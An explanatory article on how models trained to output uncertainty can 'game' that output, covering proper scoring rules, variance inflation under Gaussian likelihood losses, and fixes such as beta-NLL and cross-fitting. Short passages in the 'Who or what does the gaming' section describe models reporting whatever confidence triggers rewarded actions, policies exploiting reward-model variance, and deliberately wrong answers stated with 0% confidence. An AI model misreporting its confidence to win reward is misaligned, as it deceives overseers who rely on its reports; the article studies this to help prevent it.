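# Can a Model Game Its Own Uncertainty Output?

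## What a learned uncertainty output is and what gaming it means

A learned uncertainty output is a number or phrase that a machine learning model learns to produce alongside its answer to indicate how wrong the answer may be. Developers use such outputs to decide when to trust a model, where to collect more data and when to call in a person. But the output is also shaped by training, which improves whatever the training score measures. A model games its uncertainty output when the output earns a better score, in training or in evaluation, without becoming more accurate, whether or not anyone intended this.

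The form of the output varies by system, but in a network that estimates distances from a photograph, it is usually a variance. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) split the last part of such a network in two, so that it predicts both a distance and a variance for every pixel. The variance is roughly the expected squared error. It should be high for a featureless wall, which has few depth cues, and low for a richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines.

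A reward model can also output a variance. Developers train this network on human preferences to score responses, then use the scores to train another model. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes a design that outputs a Gaussian distribution instead of a single score. For example, a correct sum and a decent poem might both get a mean score of 2.0, with a variance of 0.1 for the sum and 1.5 for the poem, because people disagree more about poems.

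A language model can write its uncertainty in its answer, as in "Canberra, 95% sure". In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) suggest a chatbot that displays a confidence score next to each answer.

### Noise, ignorance and calibration

Uncertainty in a model's answer can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as jitter in a sensor's readings, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Kendall and Gal define it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data".

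Researchers disagree about how to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. One of its examples is important for variance outputs. A straight line fitted to data that follow a parabola will miss by a wide margin, however many points are added. Some researchers call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, since no amount of data removes it as long as the model stays a straight line. Others object that the choice of model doesn't change the noise in the data, and that a better curve would remove the error.

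A network that predicts a large variance on inputs it has failed to learn is like that straight line. Its variance is correct on the first view but overstates the noise (variance inflation) on the second. The second view is more useful for detecting gaming, because on the first the inflated variance is correct by definition.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the other half of the distinction. Suppose one hidden coin flip determines every label in region B, while all the training data come from region A, where each label is a separate, unrelated coin flip. The training data contain no information about the hidden flip, and the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty classifies all of the model's uncertainty about B as epistemic. Yet no number of additional samples from A would reduce that uncertainty, while one sample from B would eliminate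 it. More data therefore reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from the right region.

Aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. *Position* (2026), a later paper that argues for representing uncertainty with joint distributions, finds that researchers still redefine the terms implicitly and inconsistently from study to study. To interpret an estimate labeled "epistemic", a reader needs to know how it was computed.

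A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Rudner and Toner give the example of a model that reads eye scans. Of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease, 80% should show disease.

Calibration is a modest requirement. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those ten occasions. A forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. For this reason, forecasters aim to make predictions as sharp (as concentrated) as possible, subject to calibration, an aim that Gneiting and Raftery (2005) repeat in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

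### Learning from outcomes

The training data contain the right answer for an ordinary prediction but not for an uncertainty output. A patient's record shows disease or no disease, not a 30% chance of disease. A depth sensor records one distance per pixel, but not how large the network's error is likely to be. Repeated measurements or a panel of annotators could give a fair idea of the noise. But the model's ignorance changes with every training step, so nobody could write it into a dataset beforehand.

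Developers therefore train the report indirectly, by scoring it against outcomes. Kendall and Gal stress that their network needs no "uncertainty labels". It learns the variance by minimizing the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which divides the squared error by the predicted variance and adds a penalty that grows with that variance. Language models learn next-word probabilities similarly, from the words that actually came next.

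As a result, very little constrains the report. One dry day cannot refute a 30% chance of rain. Only the average score over many cases can distinguish a truthful report from an untruthful one, so it matters a great deal whether the truthful report actually gets the best average.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Some scores reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. Suppose her score is the probability she placed on whatever happened. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she instead reports 100%, her expected score is 0.7. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this kind of incentive to motivate the search for better scoring rules.

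A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define it through a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes a distribution P minimises her expected penalty by reporting P, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. (Many authors flip the sign and speak of a reward to maximise, which changes nothing.)

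The Brier score is the easiest case to check. An event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report q appears only in the second term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for an honest report of 70%, 0.25 for a cautious 50%, and 0.30 for 100%. The first term, p(1 − p), is the loss due to noise, and no report can lower it.

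The score also catches the forecaster who is calibrated and useless. Brier's ten real forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for the constant 30%. (Brier added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figures.)

Machine learning mostly uses other members of the family. One is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it is strictly proper. For a Gaussian, it equals the variance loss above, up to a constant. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that it is also the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models. Gneiting and Raftery note that when a model learns by choosing the parameters with the best average score on a sample, those parameters approach the true ones as the sample grows, under suitable conditions.

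The two lines of algebra show that the usual losses reward honesty only under several assumptions, which leaves a lot of room for gaming.

The algebra treats p as a constant, which assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event. Pushing p towards 0 or 1 lowers the first term, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that when predictions affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is generally not an honest one. A language model that writes both the answer and the confidence also influences the event it is forecasting. It could give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect Brier score.

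The proof also assumes that every report is scored. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, study a company that asks an expert how likely each of several marketing campaigns is to reach a sales goal, runs one of them, and never learns how the others would have done. Suppose campaign A would succeed with probability 60% and campaign B with probability 10%, and the company runs whichever gets the higher forecast and applies the Brier score to that forecast alone. If the expert reports honestly, the company runs A and the expert's expected penalty is 0.24. If the expert lowers the forecast for A to 5% and leaves B at 10%, the company runs B and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. Chen and Kash cite a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no strictly proper scoring rule exists when the company chooses its campaign deterministically. Such a rule does exist for some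 randomised ways of choosing.

A proper rule encourages honest reporting only if nothing besides the score depends on the report. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that an expert's other stakes in an event affect the probabilities the expert reports, even under a proper rule. Human forecasters' attitudes to risk also affect their reports. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that, for the quadratic score and particular utility functions, risk-averse people report something close to a uniform distribution, while risk-seeking people report a very sharp one. Attitude to risk is probably the smallest concern for a network, since ordinary training minimises the plain average of the loss.

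An evaluator can also reward hedging by accident. Forecasters often divide a score by the difference between the scores of a reference forecast and a perfect one, to get a "skill score" that can be compared across places and seasons. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the result is generally improper even when the original score was proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

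### Who or what does the gaming

Brier was already worried about forecasters, people with reputations to protect, "playing the system" by studying the scoring formula instead of the weather. With a learned uncertainty output, the cause of gaming may be a person, another model, how someone uses the output, or the training process alone. A remedy for one of these causes may not work for another.

In the most familiar case, a model's owner distorts the uncertainty report on purpose. A firm that sells a diagnostic system could narrow the displayed error bars to make the product look decisive. The training has not failed, so changing the loss function would not help. Chen and Kash describe the human counterpart, an expert who has a stake in a decision and misreports in the hope of bringing it about.

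A model's reported confidence can also become inaccurate because of the actions it triggers, even if no one intends to deceive. Zhang and colleagues survey agents in which high uncertainty makes the model abstain, call a search tool or ask a person. If training then rewards the final result and penalizes each request for help, the model earns the most reward by reporting whatever confidence triggers the best-rewarded action, whether or not that confidence is accurate. Some methods use the confidence itself as the reward. Zhang and colleagues caution that overconfidence in these methods may lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high measured reward without behaving as the designers wanted.

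A second model can also exploit the uncertainty output. A model trained on a reward model's scores, called the policy, tends to find responses that score well but are poor. One defence is to subtract a penalty where the reward model reports a high variance. But the variance is a learned output too, and a policy that tries enough responses will come to favour those with too high a score and too low a variance. The reward model plays no active part in this and may have been well calibrated on its training data. The problem arises because an optimiser now selects the responses it scores.

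Finally, even without an agent, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, can settle on a solution that raises the predicted variance instead of improving the prediction. In the variance loss, predicting a high variance for an example reduces the influence of its error and adds only a small penalty. Kendall and Gal present this effect, "learned loss attenuation", as a benefit because it lets the network discount wrong labels. However, the network can also discount examples that are merely hard. The theorem about proper scores still holds, since it identifies the best report but doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

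It is debatable whether this last case should be called "gaming". The network has no belief for its variance to misrepresent, and Oesterheld and colleagues call a model's reports honest only on the assumption that the model has explicit beliefs. An objector could fairly say that the network just fits its data badly. The argument for the word is that an ordinary bad fit shows up as a high loss, whereas here the network lowers its loss by assigning the examples a high variance, as if they were noisy, and someone who watches only the loss will mistake that for progress.

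## How predicting more variance lowers the loss on hard examples

A network that outputs a mean and a variance can lower its training loss on a hard example by improving the mean or by raising the variance. Raising the variance is often much quicker, and it shrinks the gradient that would improve the mean.

### The arithmetic of a hard example

Let e be the error on one example (the label minus the predicted mean) and let v be the predicted variance. Leaving out a constant, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

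L = ½ log v + e² / (2v).

A larger v shrinks the term with e² but increases ½ log v. If v is the same constant everywhere, minimising the loss just means minimising the squared error. *Halo* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, uses this to explain the ordinary squared-error loss as a Gaussian likelihood that assumes equal noise at every point.

With e fixed, the slope of L in v is (v − e²) / (2v²), which is negative when v is below e² and positive when v is above it. So the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, where L = log |e| + ½.

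The slope of L in the predicted mean has size |e| / v. Call this the pull on the mean, since it sets how hard an example pushes the prediction towards its label. Here are the figures for an error of 10, before and after the variance adjusts, and for an easy example whose variance already fits its error:

| | Error | Variance | Loss | Pull on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard example, variance not yet adjusted | 10 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
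| Hard example, variance inflated | 10 | 100 | 2.80 | 0.1 |
| Easy example | 0.1 | 0.01 | −1.80 | 10 |

Inflating the variance removes 94% of the loss on the hard example without reducing the prediction's error. The gradient with respect to the prediction is now a hundred times larger for the easy example than for the hard one. Under squared error the ratio would be reversed, because that gradient is proportional to the error. All the predictions come from the same weights, and each training step updates those weights using the combined gradients from all the examples, so the easy examples now largely determine how the weights change. This holds for any network trained on this loss, including a reward model with a variance output.

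The loss is also more sensitive to the variance than to the mean at the start. Kendall and Gal have their network output log v, which is numerically more stable than outputting v. In the top row of the table, the slope of L in log v has a magnitude of 49.5, about five times that of the slope in the mean. Raising the variance over a whole region may also take little more than changing one offset, whereas correcting the mean may require a shape that the network hasn't learned yet.

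The network would do better still by learning the hard example. Reducing the error to 0.1 and setting the variance to match would give a loss of −1.80 on that example, compared with 2.80 from inflating the variance. The optimum is where a proper score should put it, so the problem arises during training. Once the variance matches the squared error, the loss is log |e| + ½, and halving any error lowers it by log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 10 to 5 or from 0.1 to 0.05. Half the squared error, by comparison, would fall by 37.5 in the first case and by less than 0.004 in the second. If good predictions are easier to improve than bad ones, gradient descent will improve the good ones.

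The loss can also have local minima, where any small change to the predicted mean raises the loss even though a better solution exists further away. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) shows this in a simple example by plotting the loss against the predicted mean, using the best variance for each mean.

### What the inventors already knew

Nix and Weigend described both the benefit and the pitfall in the mid-1990s in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, where they added an output unit to a small network so that it could learn its own error bars.

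They saw the division by v as a benefit and called it "weighted regression". The network learns faster where noise is low and slower where noise is high, so outliers don't keep it from fitting the regions it could fit well. This helped on 1,000 artificial points with known, varying noise. The squared error on fresh data, as a share of the labels' variance, fell from 0.593 with squared-error training to 0.570 with weighted regression, and a perfect model would have scored 0.563. The network predicted much better in the low-noise region and slightly worse in the high-noise one.

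But they warned against applying this weighting early in training. Before the network has learned much, a large error isn't evidence that an example is noisy, but the loss still gives the example less weight, and "little subsequent learning takes place for these patterns". They therefore trained the mean alone first. Climate researchers took the same precaution in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026).

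Their other experiment, on recordings of a laser's intensity, shows that a variance output measures more than the noise in the data. The noise was known to be rounding error of at most 0.5 either way, the same everywhere, but the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.50 to 6.92. Nix and Weigend attributed the excess to "model misspecification", meaning that the network modeled the laser poorly in some places.

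Nix and Weigend trained the network in stages, which shows where the drop in loss came from. On the evaluation data, the average loss was 7.213 before the network had learned any local variances, 5.628 after it learned them with the mean frozen, and 5.564 after mean and variance had trained together. So about 96% of the improvement came without any change in the predictions. This was the intended result, since they wanted to map where the model was weak. But a reader who took the error bars for noise in the laser would have been off by more than a factor of ten in places.

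If labels scatter around the true value with variance σ², and the network misses the true value by b, the expected squared error is σ² + b². Predicting that sum as the variance gives the lowest expected loss. The predicted variance then matches the total expected squared error but overstates the label noise by b².

### A sine curve unlearned after ten million updates

The joint loss became standard despite Nix and Weigend's warning. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed that it can fail badly on a task that looks trivial. Their data were 1,000 evenly spaced points on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4, covering twelve full periods, with added noise that had a standard deviation of only 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates,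 while one trained with the Gaussian NLL had still not learned the curve after ten million.

The network started with essentially the best straight line and set its variance to match the errors. Then it slowly began to fit the curve from the left and got stuck in the trap from the table, this time at the scale of a whole dataset. A flat line through this sine misses by about 0.28 (root mean square), so the best variance for the unlearned stretch is about 0.08, while the true noise variance is 0.0001. The variance output overstates the noise roughly 800-fold there, and each point gets about an 800th of the weight of a point on a well-fitted stretch. The average loss on the unlearned stretch is about −0.8, but it would be about −4.1 if the network had learned it.

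Seitzer and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that early in training the network's internal features are nearly linear in the input, and the errors above and below the straight line cancel, so no small change to the line helps. A network trained on squared error faces the same difficulty but gets past it. The second cause is how NLL weights the errors. As soon as the network fits one stretch of the input a little better, the predicted variance there drops and that stretch has more influence on training, at the expense of the rest. They call this "rich get richer".

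They also show that the gradient reaching the mean is, up to a constant, the gradient of squared error on a resampled dataset, where the chance of drawing a point is proportional to 1/v. With 1,000 points, uniform sampling would draw each one with probability 10⁻³. For points in the badly fitted region, the effective probability fell during training to about 10⁻⁵, roughly a hundredth of the uniform rate.

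The failure recurred with other random seeds, and none of the optimiser settings that Seitzer and colleagues tried brought the root-mean-square error below 0.1, although 0.01 was achievable. Larger networks and higher learning rates helped somewhat. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* reports a similar failure on a sine curve, where the network learned the curve well if it started training the mean before the variance. So the network could represent the function, and the failure came from training the mean and variance together from the start.

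A clean sine curve is an unusual dataset, with almost no noise and a lot of structure. The more worrying result comes from a simulation in which an agent slides an object along a line and the network predicts how far the object will move next. Trained with the NLL, the network fitted the easy cases very accurately but left a long tail of hard ones with large errors and high predicted variances. Seitzer and colleagues found that this tail held "the most important data points", the ones that captured non-trivial physical interactions. Presumably these are the moments when the agent hits the object. A planner that relied on this model would get a plausible but misleading warning of noise for those interactions.

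The damage varied widely by task. They searched 96 configurations per loss on the sliding task and on a simulated robot arm that picks up objects, then compared the best ones on held-out data. On the sliding task, the NLL's root-mean-square error was 0.0192, almost three times the 0.0068 for squared error. On the robot arm, the gap was about 60%, and the effective sampling probabilities showed that training had almost entirely skipped some points. On twelve standard tabular datasets, squared error was always the most accurate loss or statistically tied with it, while this was true of the NLL on only five. On some datasets, such as the wine-quality data, the two were practically equal.

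This can be hard to see in ordinary training curves. The average error flattens out and looks converged, while the network may still be refining points it already predicts well, where gains are too small to move the average. Seitzer and colleagues suggest plotting a histogram of the errors on a logarithmic scale. On the sliding data, the histogram for the NLL had several humps and a long tail of neglected points, while the one for squared error had a single hump.

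The same behaviour keeps appearing in other fields. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics paper, warns that training may raise the variance where predictions are poor without correcting them. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) still lists inaccurate means and inflated variances among the known problems of this kind of training. Variances can also collapse towards zero. Fixes include beta-NLL, a reweighted loss from Seitzer and colleagues.

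### The case for ignoring some examples

Kendall and Gal wanted this down-weighting because squared error lets the most inaccurate labels in a depth map pull the network's predictions towards them. They also considered whether the network might predict high variance everywhere, and answered that the log term penalises this. The penalty is mild, though. Raising the variance from 1 to 100 adds 2.3 to the loss through the log term, but in the example above it lowers the error term by 49.5.

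Their results support them. On Make3D, a set of photographs with depths from a laser scanner, the variance output cut the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. When the task was labelling the parts of indoor scenes, it raised the overlap with the correct regions from 36.5% to 37.1%. The root-mean-square error on Make3D, which depends mostly on the largest misses, barely changed (3.92 without the variance output, 3.93 with it). We would expect this if the network traded accuracy on its worst pixels for accuracy elsewhere, but one pair of numbers can't establish that it did.

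For depth, they actually trained with a Laplace distribution, whose loss is log b + |e| / b for a predicted scale b. The mechanism is the same. The loss is lowest when b = |e|, and the gradient on the mean then has size 1 / |e|, which is again 0.1 for an error of 10 and 10 for an error of 0.1.

Kendall and Gal also have evidence that their variance output mostly captured noise. They trained on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D. The test error fell from 5.76 to 3.87, but the average predicted variance hardly changed (0.506, 0.521 and 0.485). If the variance output had been compensating for missing data, it should have shrunk as the training set grew. This is a good check, but it would probably miss a failure like the one on the sine curve, where data were plentiful and training got stuck. Another of their findings suggests that the variance output captures more than noise. A network that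 models only one of the two kinds of uncertainty ranks pixels much like a network that models only the other, and they conclude that each kind tends to compensate when the other is missing.

Seitzer and colleagues also trained a depth network on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes that Kendall and Gal had used. Training with the NLL gave a root-mean-square error of 0.385, only slightly worse than the 0.378 from squared error. So the two sides disagree mostly because their data differ. Kendall and Gal saw high variance at object edges, on reflective surfaces and at long distances, where a single photograph often leaves the depth unclear. A network loses little by giving such pixels less weight. The sine curve had almost no noise, so the network could have learned to fix nearly every large error.

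Seitzer and colleagues accept this. They call the NLL's behaviour appropriate when the variance reflects real noise, and they want the modeller to choose how much weight hard examples get. That seems right to me, but the modeller then has to know which examples are hard because of real noise.

Published descriptions of the loss often omit this. *P-Guide* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, proves that a large predicted variance reduces the contribution of "hard or noisy examples" and presents the reduction as an advantage for both kinds.

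### Why one label cannot settle it

Engineers calibrate an ordinary sensor by holding the input fixed, taking many readings and looking at the spread. Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021) point out in *f-Cal* that this doesn't work for a network, because the dataset usually has one label per input and no noise-free label to compare it with.

Suppose the network predicts 20 and the label is 30. Labels for this input may scatter widely around 20, with this one landing high, or the label may be 30 every time and the network has not learned it. The error is 10 in both cases, so the loss and both of its slopes are identical, and gradient descent takes the same step. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) note in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* that a single observation gives no maximum-likelihood estimate of a variance unless the mean is already known. During training, the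 network is still learning the mean.

If the true function is smooth, neighbouring inputs can help distinguish a poor fit from noise. Each period of the sine curve has about 83 points, so the errors around a flat line are positive for some 40 points in a row and then negative for the next 40. Noise would flip the sign at random. A plot of the errors makes the difference obvious, but the NLL adds up the errors point by point, regardless of their order. The pattern affects training only as far as the network's features can already express it, and on the stuck stretch they were too flat for that.

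Repeated labels for the same input would show whether a model's predicted variance matches the real spread, and some datasets have them. Detlefsen and colleagues compared the two using more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, which give over a hundred readings for each day of the year. Bhatt and colleagues consider repeated labeling impractical for most image or robot data.

The confusion causes problems when the variance also guides data collection. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which atmospheric data to label, notes that the NLL can weaken the training signal for the mean where noise dominates. Someone who avoids high-variance regions because they look noisy may also avoid regions that the network could still learn.

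### Rare targets

Rare examples should be especially vulnerable, because a network has had little chance to learn them and their errors start out large. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this as "optimization laziness" in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*. They study regression where some target values are scarce, such as guessing ages from photographs when few of the people are very old. In their illustration, the predicted standard deviation is about 2 years for a common age and 10 for a clear photograph of an 80-year-old. Each photograph of an 80-year-old then gets a twenty-fifth of the weight of one showing a common age, and there are also fewer of them.

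Their proof generalises the arithmetic above. Whenever e² exceeds v, a gradient step raises v. The only stable point is v = e², and Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, converges to it faster. At that point, the pull on the mean is 1 / |e|, which approaches zero as the error grows. But the proof assumes that e stays fixed while v moves, and in a real network the mean can move too. Whether the mean or the variance moves faster is an empirical question.

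The stakes can be high. One of their datasets covers variants of a viral shell protein. The share of active variants falls from about 10% to 0.3% as mutations accumulate, and the unusual variants that stay active are the ones a researcher hopes to find.

Zhou and colleagues compared the joint NLL with plain squared error on targets that had fewer than 20 training examples in their range. The NLL did slightly worse on all three datasets. Its mean absolute error was 14.28 years, against 13.38 for squared error, on AgeDB, 25.84 years against 25.55 on IMDB-WIKI (both collections of faces), and 7.88 against 7.37 on the protein data. For AgeDB and the protein data, the tables also list a geometric mean error for the NLL that is larger than the ordinary mean error, which is impossible if both come from the same set of errors.

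The NLL also did not consistently harm rare targets more than common ones. On AgeDB it raised the error by about 7% for rare ages and 3% for common ones, which fits the theory, but on IMDB-WIKI the increases were about 1% and 3%, respectively.

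## Training a variance output that does not hide what the model failed to learn

### Reweighting the loss

The cheapest repair for variance inflation is one extra factor in the loss. The Gaussian NLL divides each example's pull on the mean by the predicted variance v, so Seitzer and colleagues multiply part of that variance back in. Their loss, beta-NLL, is

L = ⌊v^β⌋ × (½ log v + e² / (2v)),

where e is the error and the developer sets β between 0 and 1. The brackets stand for a stop-gradient: training computes v^β as usual but treats it as a constant when working out how to change the weights.

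Without the stop-gradient, the loss at β = 1 would be ½ v log v + ½ e², which is lowest at v ≈ 0.37 whatever the error, so the variance output would carry no information. The stop-gradient holds the factor constant, so the best variance is still e² and β only changes how strongly each example affects the weights.

The pull on the mean becomes |e| / v^(1−β). The table below lists this pull for the hard and easy examples of the previous section, with variances that already match their errors. The last two columns show test results from the simulated sliding task, where plain squared error reached 0.0068.

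| β | Pull, hard example (error 10) | Pull, easy example (error 0.1) | Sliding task, root-mean-square error | Sliding task, log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary NLL) | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0192 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.0064 | 9.28 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 |

At β = 0.5, all examples whose predicted variance matches their squared error produce gradients of equal size on the predicted mean, as they would under absolute error. At β = 1, the gradient on the mean is the same as under squared error.

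With beta-NLL, the hard example still gets a variance of 100 while its error is 10, but the model keeps learning the mean, so the variance can come down again. Because v^β rescales the loss, its value no longer measures the model's quality, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary NLL and the root-mean-square error instead.

They recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. It fitted the sine curve that the NLL had failed to fit, and on the robot arm it cut the error from 0.00163 to 0.00096. Gains elsewhere were less consistent. On the twelve tabular datasets, β = 0.5 was the most accurate loss or tied for most accurate on seven, two more than the NLL but well short of squared error. In the depth network, it lowered the error slightly, to 0.379, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50, so the variances fitted the errors less well.

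Switching to the beta-NLL loss can improve an unstable model more than restarting it or training it longer. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) compared these options on Kin8nm, a dataset where training was unstable, using an R² that measures how regularly the variance contracts, not how accurate the predictions are. The baseline scored 0.158. Keeping the best of ten restarts raised the score to 0.583, and training for 2,000 epochs raised it to 0.511, while beta-NLL with beta set to 0.5 reached 0.948. Beta-NLL produced the same kind of gain on two other datasets.

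Squared error is still not always the right choice. *Halo* gives evidence from time-series forecasting that learning a scale along with the prediction can improve the prediction itself, and its Gaussian version uses beta-NLL.

### Keeping the variance loss away from the mean

Even at β = 1, the variance can interfere with the mean, because the two outputs usually share most of the network's layers and the variance loss still changes those layers. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022), by Stirn and others, prevents this by using only squared error to train the shared layers and the mean output. The NLL, with the mean held constant, trains only the variance output. The network therefore learns its predictions as it would without a variance output, which is what "faithful" refers to.

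One of its experiments used data with isolated points at the edges. Ordinary NLL quickly fitted most of the points but missed the isolated one at X = 9.5 by a wide margin. The faithful method and beta-NLL at β = 1 both fitted the isolated points and their variances.

The separation can deprive the variance output of information it needs. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* illustrates this with two inputs, one that determines the mean of the labels and another that determines how noisy they are. Training a network only to predict the mean doesn't encourage it to retain the second input, and without that input, a variance output attached to the last layer can't predict the noise. The paper's results on QM9, a dataset of small molecules, are consistent with this explanation. For free energy, the faithful method had a slightly lower mean absolute error than training with the ordinary NLL (7.21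 against 7.55), but a much worse test NLL (−1.48 against −2.84, where lower is better). On housing prices, the faithful method had the better test NLL, so the loss of information isn't inevitable.

As a compromise, *CAAL* lets the variance loss change the shared layers at a tenth of its normal strength, but still keeps it away from the mean output. This is meant for the early rounds of data collection, when labels are few and the joint loss tends to inflate the variance. The full system raised R² by 9.6% with 45.6% fewer labels on the paper's main dataset, but it also chose its training examples differently, so those figures don't isolate the effect of the loss.

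Detlefsen and colleagues alternate between updating the mean with the variance fixed and updating the variance with the mean fixed. This is one of four changes they propose. When they tested the four one by one, drawing training batches from neighbouring points and placing a distribution over the variance had the largest effect.

### When the variance collapses

In a network large enough to memorise its training data, the variance fails in the opposite direction and becomes too small. If the network reproduces a label to within 0.001, the variance v that minimises the loss is one millionth, and the loss on that example is −6.4. For a new example with the same predicted variance and an error of 1, the loss would be about 500,000. If the training error is exactly zero, the loss reduces to ½ log v, which has no minimum. Its slope steepens as v shrinks, so v falls towards zero at an accelerating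 rate.

This is another common case of gaming by gradient descent, in which the training loss improves while the variance becomes less accurate. Detlefsen and colleagues found that an ordinary variance network severely underestimated the real spread in their daily temperature records. Two popular alternatives, a Bayesian neural network and a network that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units, did the same.

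Beta-NLL and gradient separation do not solve this problem, because both still fit the variance to errors on the training examples. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, tested them on a simulated problem with a known answer. Each of the 10,000 training examples had 200 hidden numbers and a noisy measurement of each, and the network had to infer the numbers from the measurements. Regier scored the variances by dividing the squared errors on new data by the predicted variances and averaging the results. A score of 1 means the predicted variances match the squared errors on average, and a higher score means the network is overconfident.

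| Training method | Squared error ÷ variance (target 1) | Mean squared error (best possible 0.200) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL | 1.095 | 0.234 |
| Beta-NLL, β = 1 | 1.082 | 0.233 |
| Stop-gradient on the mean | 1.090 | 0.235 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 | 0.212 |

The stop-gradient version let the variance loss update the shared layers, so this wasn't a test of the full faithful method. Both alternative losses also used settings tuned for the ordinary NLL. In a more conclusive experiment, Regier trained the mean as in the last row but fitted the variance to errors on examples that the mean networks had already seen. The mean squared error stayed at 0.212 and the score rose to 1.150, so the overconfidence came from the choice of errors used to fit the variance.

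A score of 1.095 is mild, since it means the typical error is about 5% larger than the predicted standard deviation. On a harder problem, whose noise levels varied by orders of magnitude, the ordinary NLL scored 1.505, which means the typical error was about 23% larger. With only two hidden numbers instead of 200, cross-fitting didn't help. Regier also notes that a developer whose simulator is fast enough to generate new examples at every training step doesn't have this problem.

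### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Training errors are too small by a known amount. For a given input, the expected squared error on a fresh label exceeds the expected squared error on the training label by

2 × Cov(training label, prediction).

The covariance is positive when the network has adapted to the label and zero when it was not trained on it. Cross-fitting makes the covariance zero for every example. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts and trains the mean network ten times, leaving out a different part each time. Each example then has an error from a network that did not train on it, and a separate variance network learns from those errors. This method uses all the data, but training can take about ten times as long. In Regier's application to images of distant galaxies, training time rose from under ten minutes to roughly an hour.

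*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* describes a version that needs less compute and also works on a model that is already trained. It takes a new or existing network that predicts only the mean, freezes it, and fits small linear variance outputs on held-out examples. These outputs use several intermediate layers as input, because the last layer may have discarded information that determines the noise. The final estimate averages the distributions they predict. Fitting the variance can't make the mean predictions worse, because the network that produces them is frozen.

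On most of the QM9 targets, this gave the best test NLL of the methods compared. For one energy target, it beat the jointly trained networks with only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% the size of the training set. It did worse than beta-NLL on housing prices and on a molecule's polarisability. On UMA, a model of atomic interactions trained on about 100 million molecules that would be too expensive to retrain, it lowered the NLL from 0.290 with a constant variance to −1.36. A single variance output that took all the layers as input at once had a better average calibration error but an NLL of 2.07, far worse than the constant, so averaging several outputs looks like the safer design.

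Some developers instead multiply all the predicted variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* found that jointly trained networks often ranked their variances correctly even when the scale had collapsed, and in those cases a constant is enough. In Regier's test, a constant corrected the score from 1.095 to 1.002, but it couldn't improve the means and closed only about 3% of the log-likelihood gap to cross-fitting.

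A developer who fits the variance on held-out data still can't tell how much of it is noise, because held-out errors also include systematic errors in the predicted mean.

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* also questions how common variance inflation is. It reports none in its own runs and suggests that other researchers may have stopped training when the validation NLL was best, before the mean had converged. Stopping too early may explain some published failures, which is a good reason to choose the stopping point by the error of the mean. It can't explain the failure on the sine curve, which occurred even with very long training.

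### Penalising the mean and the variance separately

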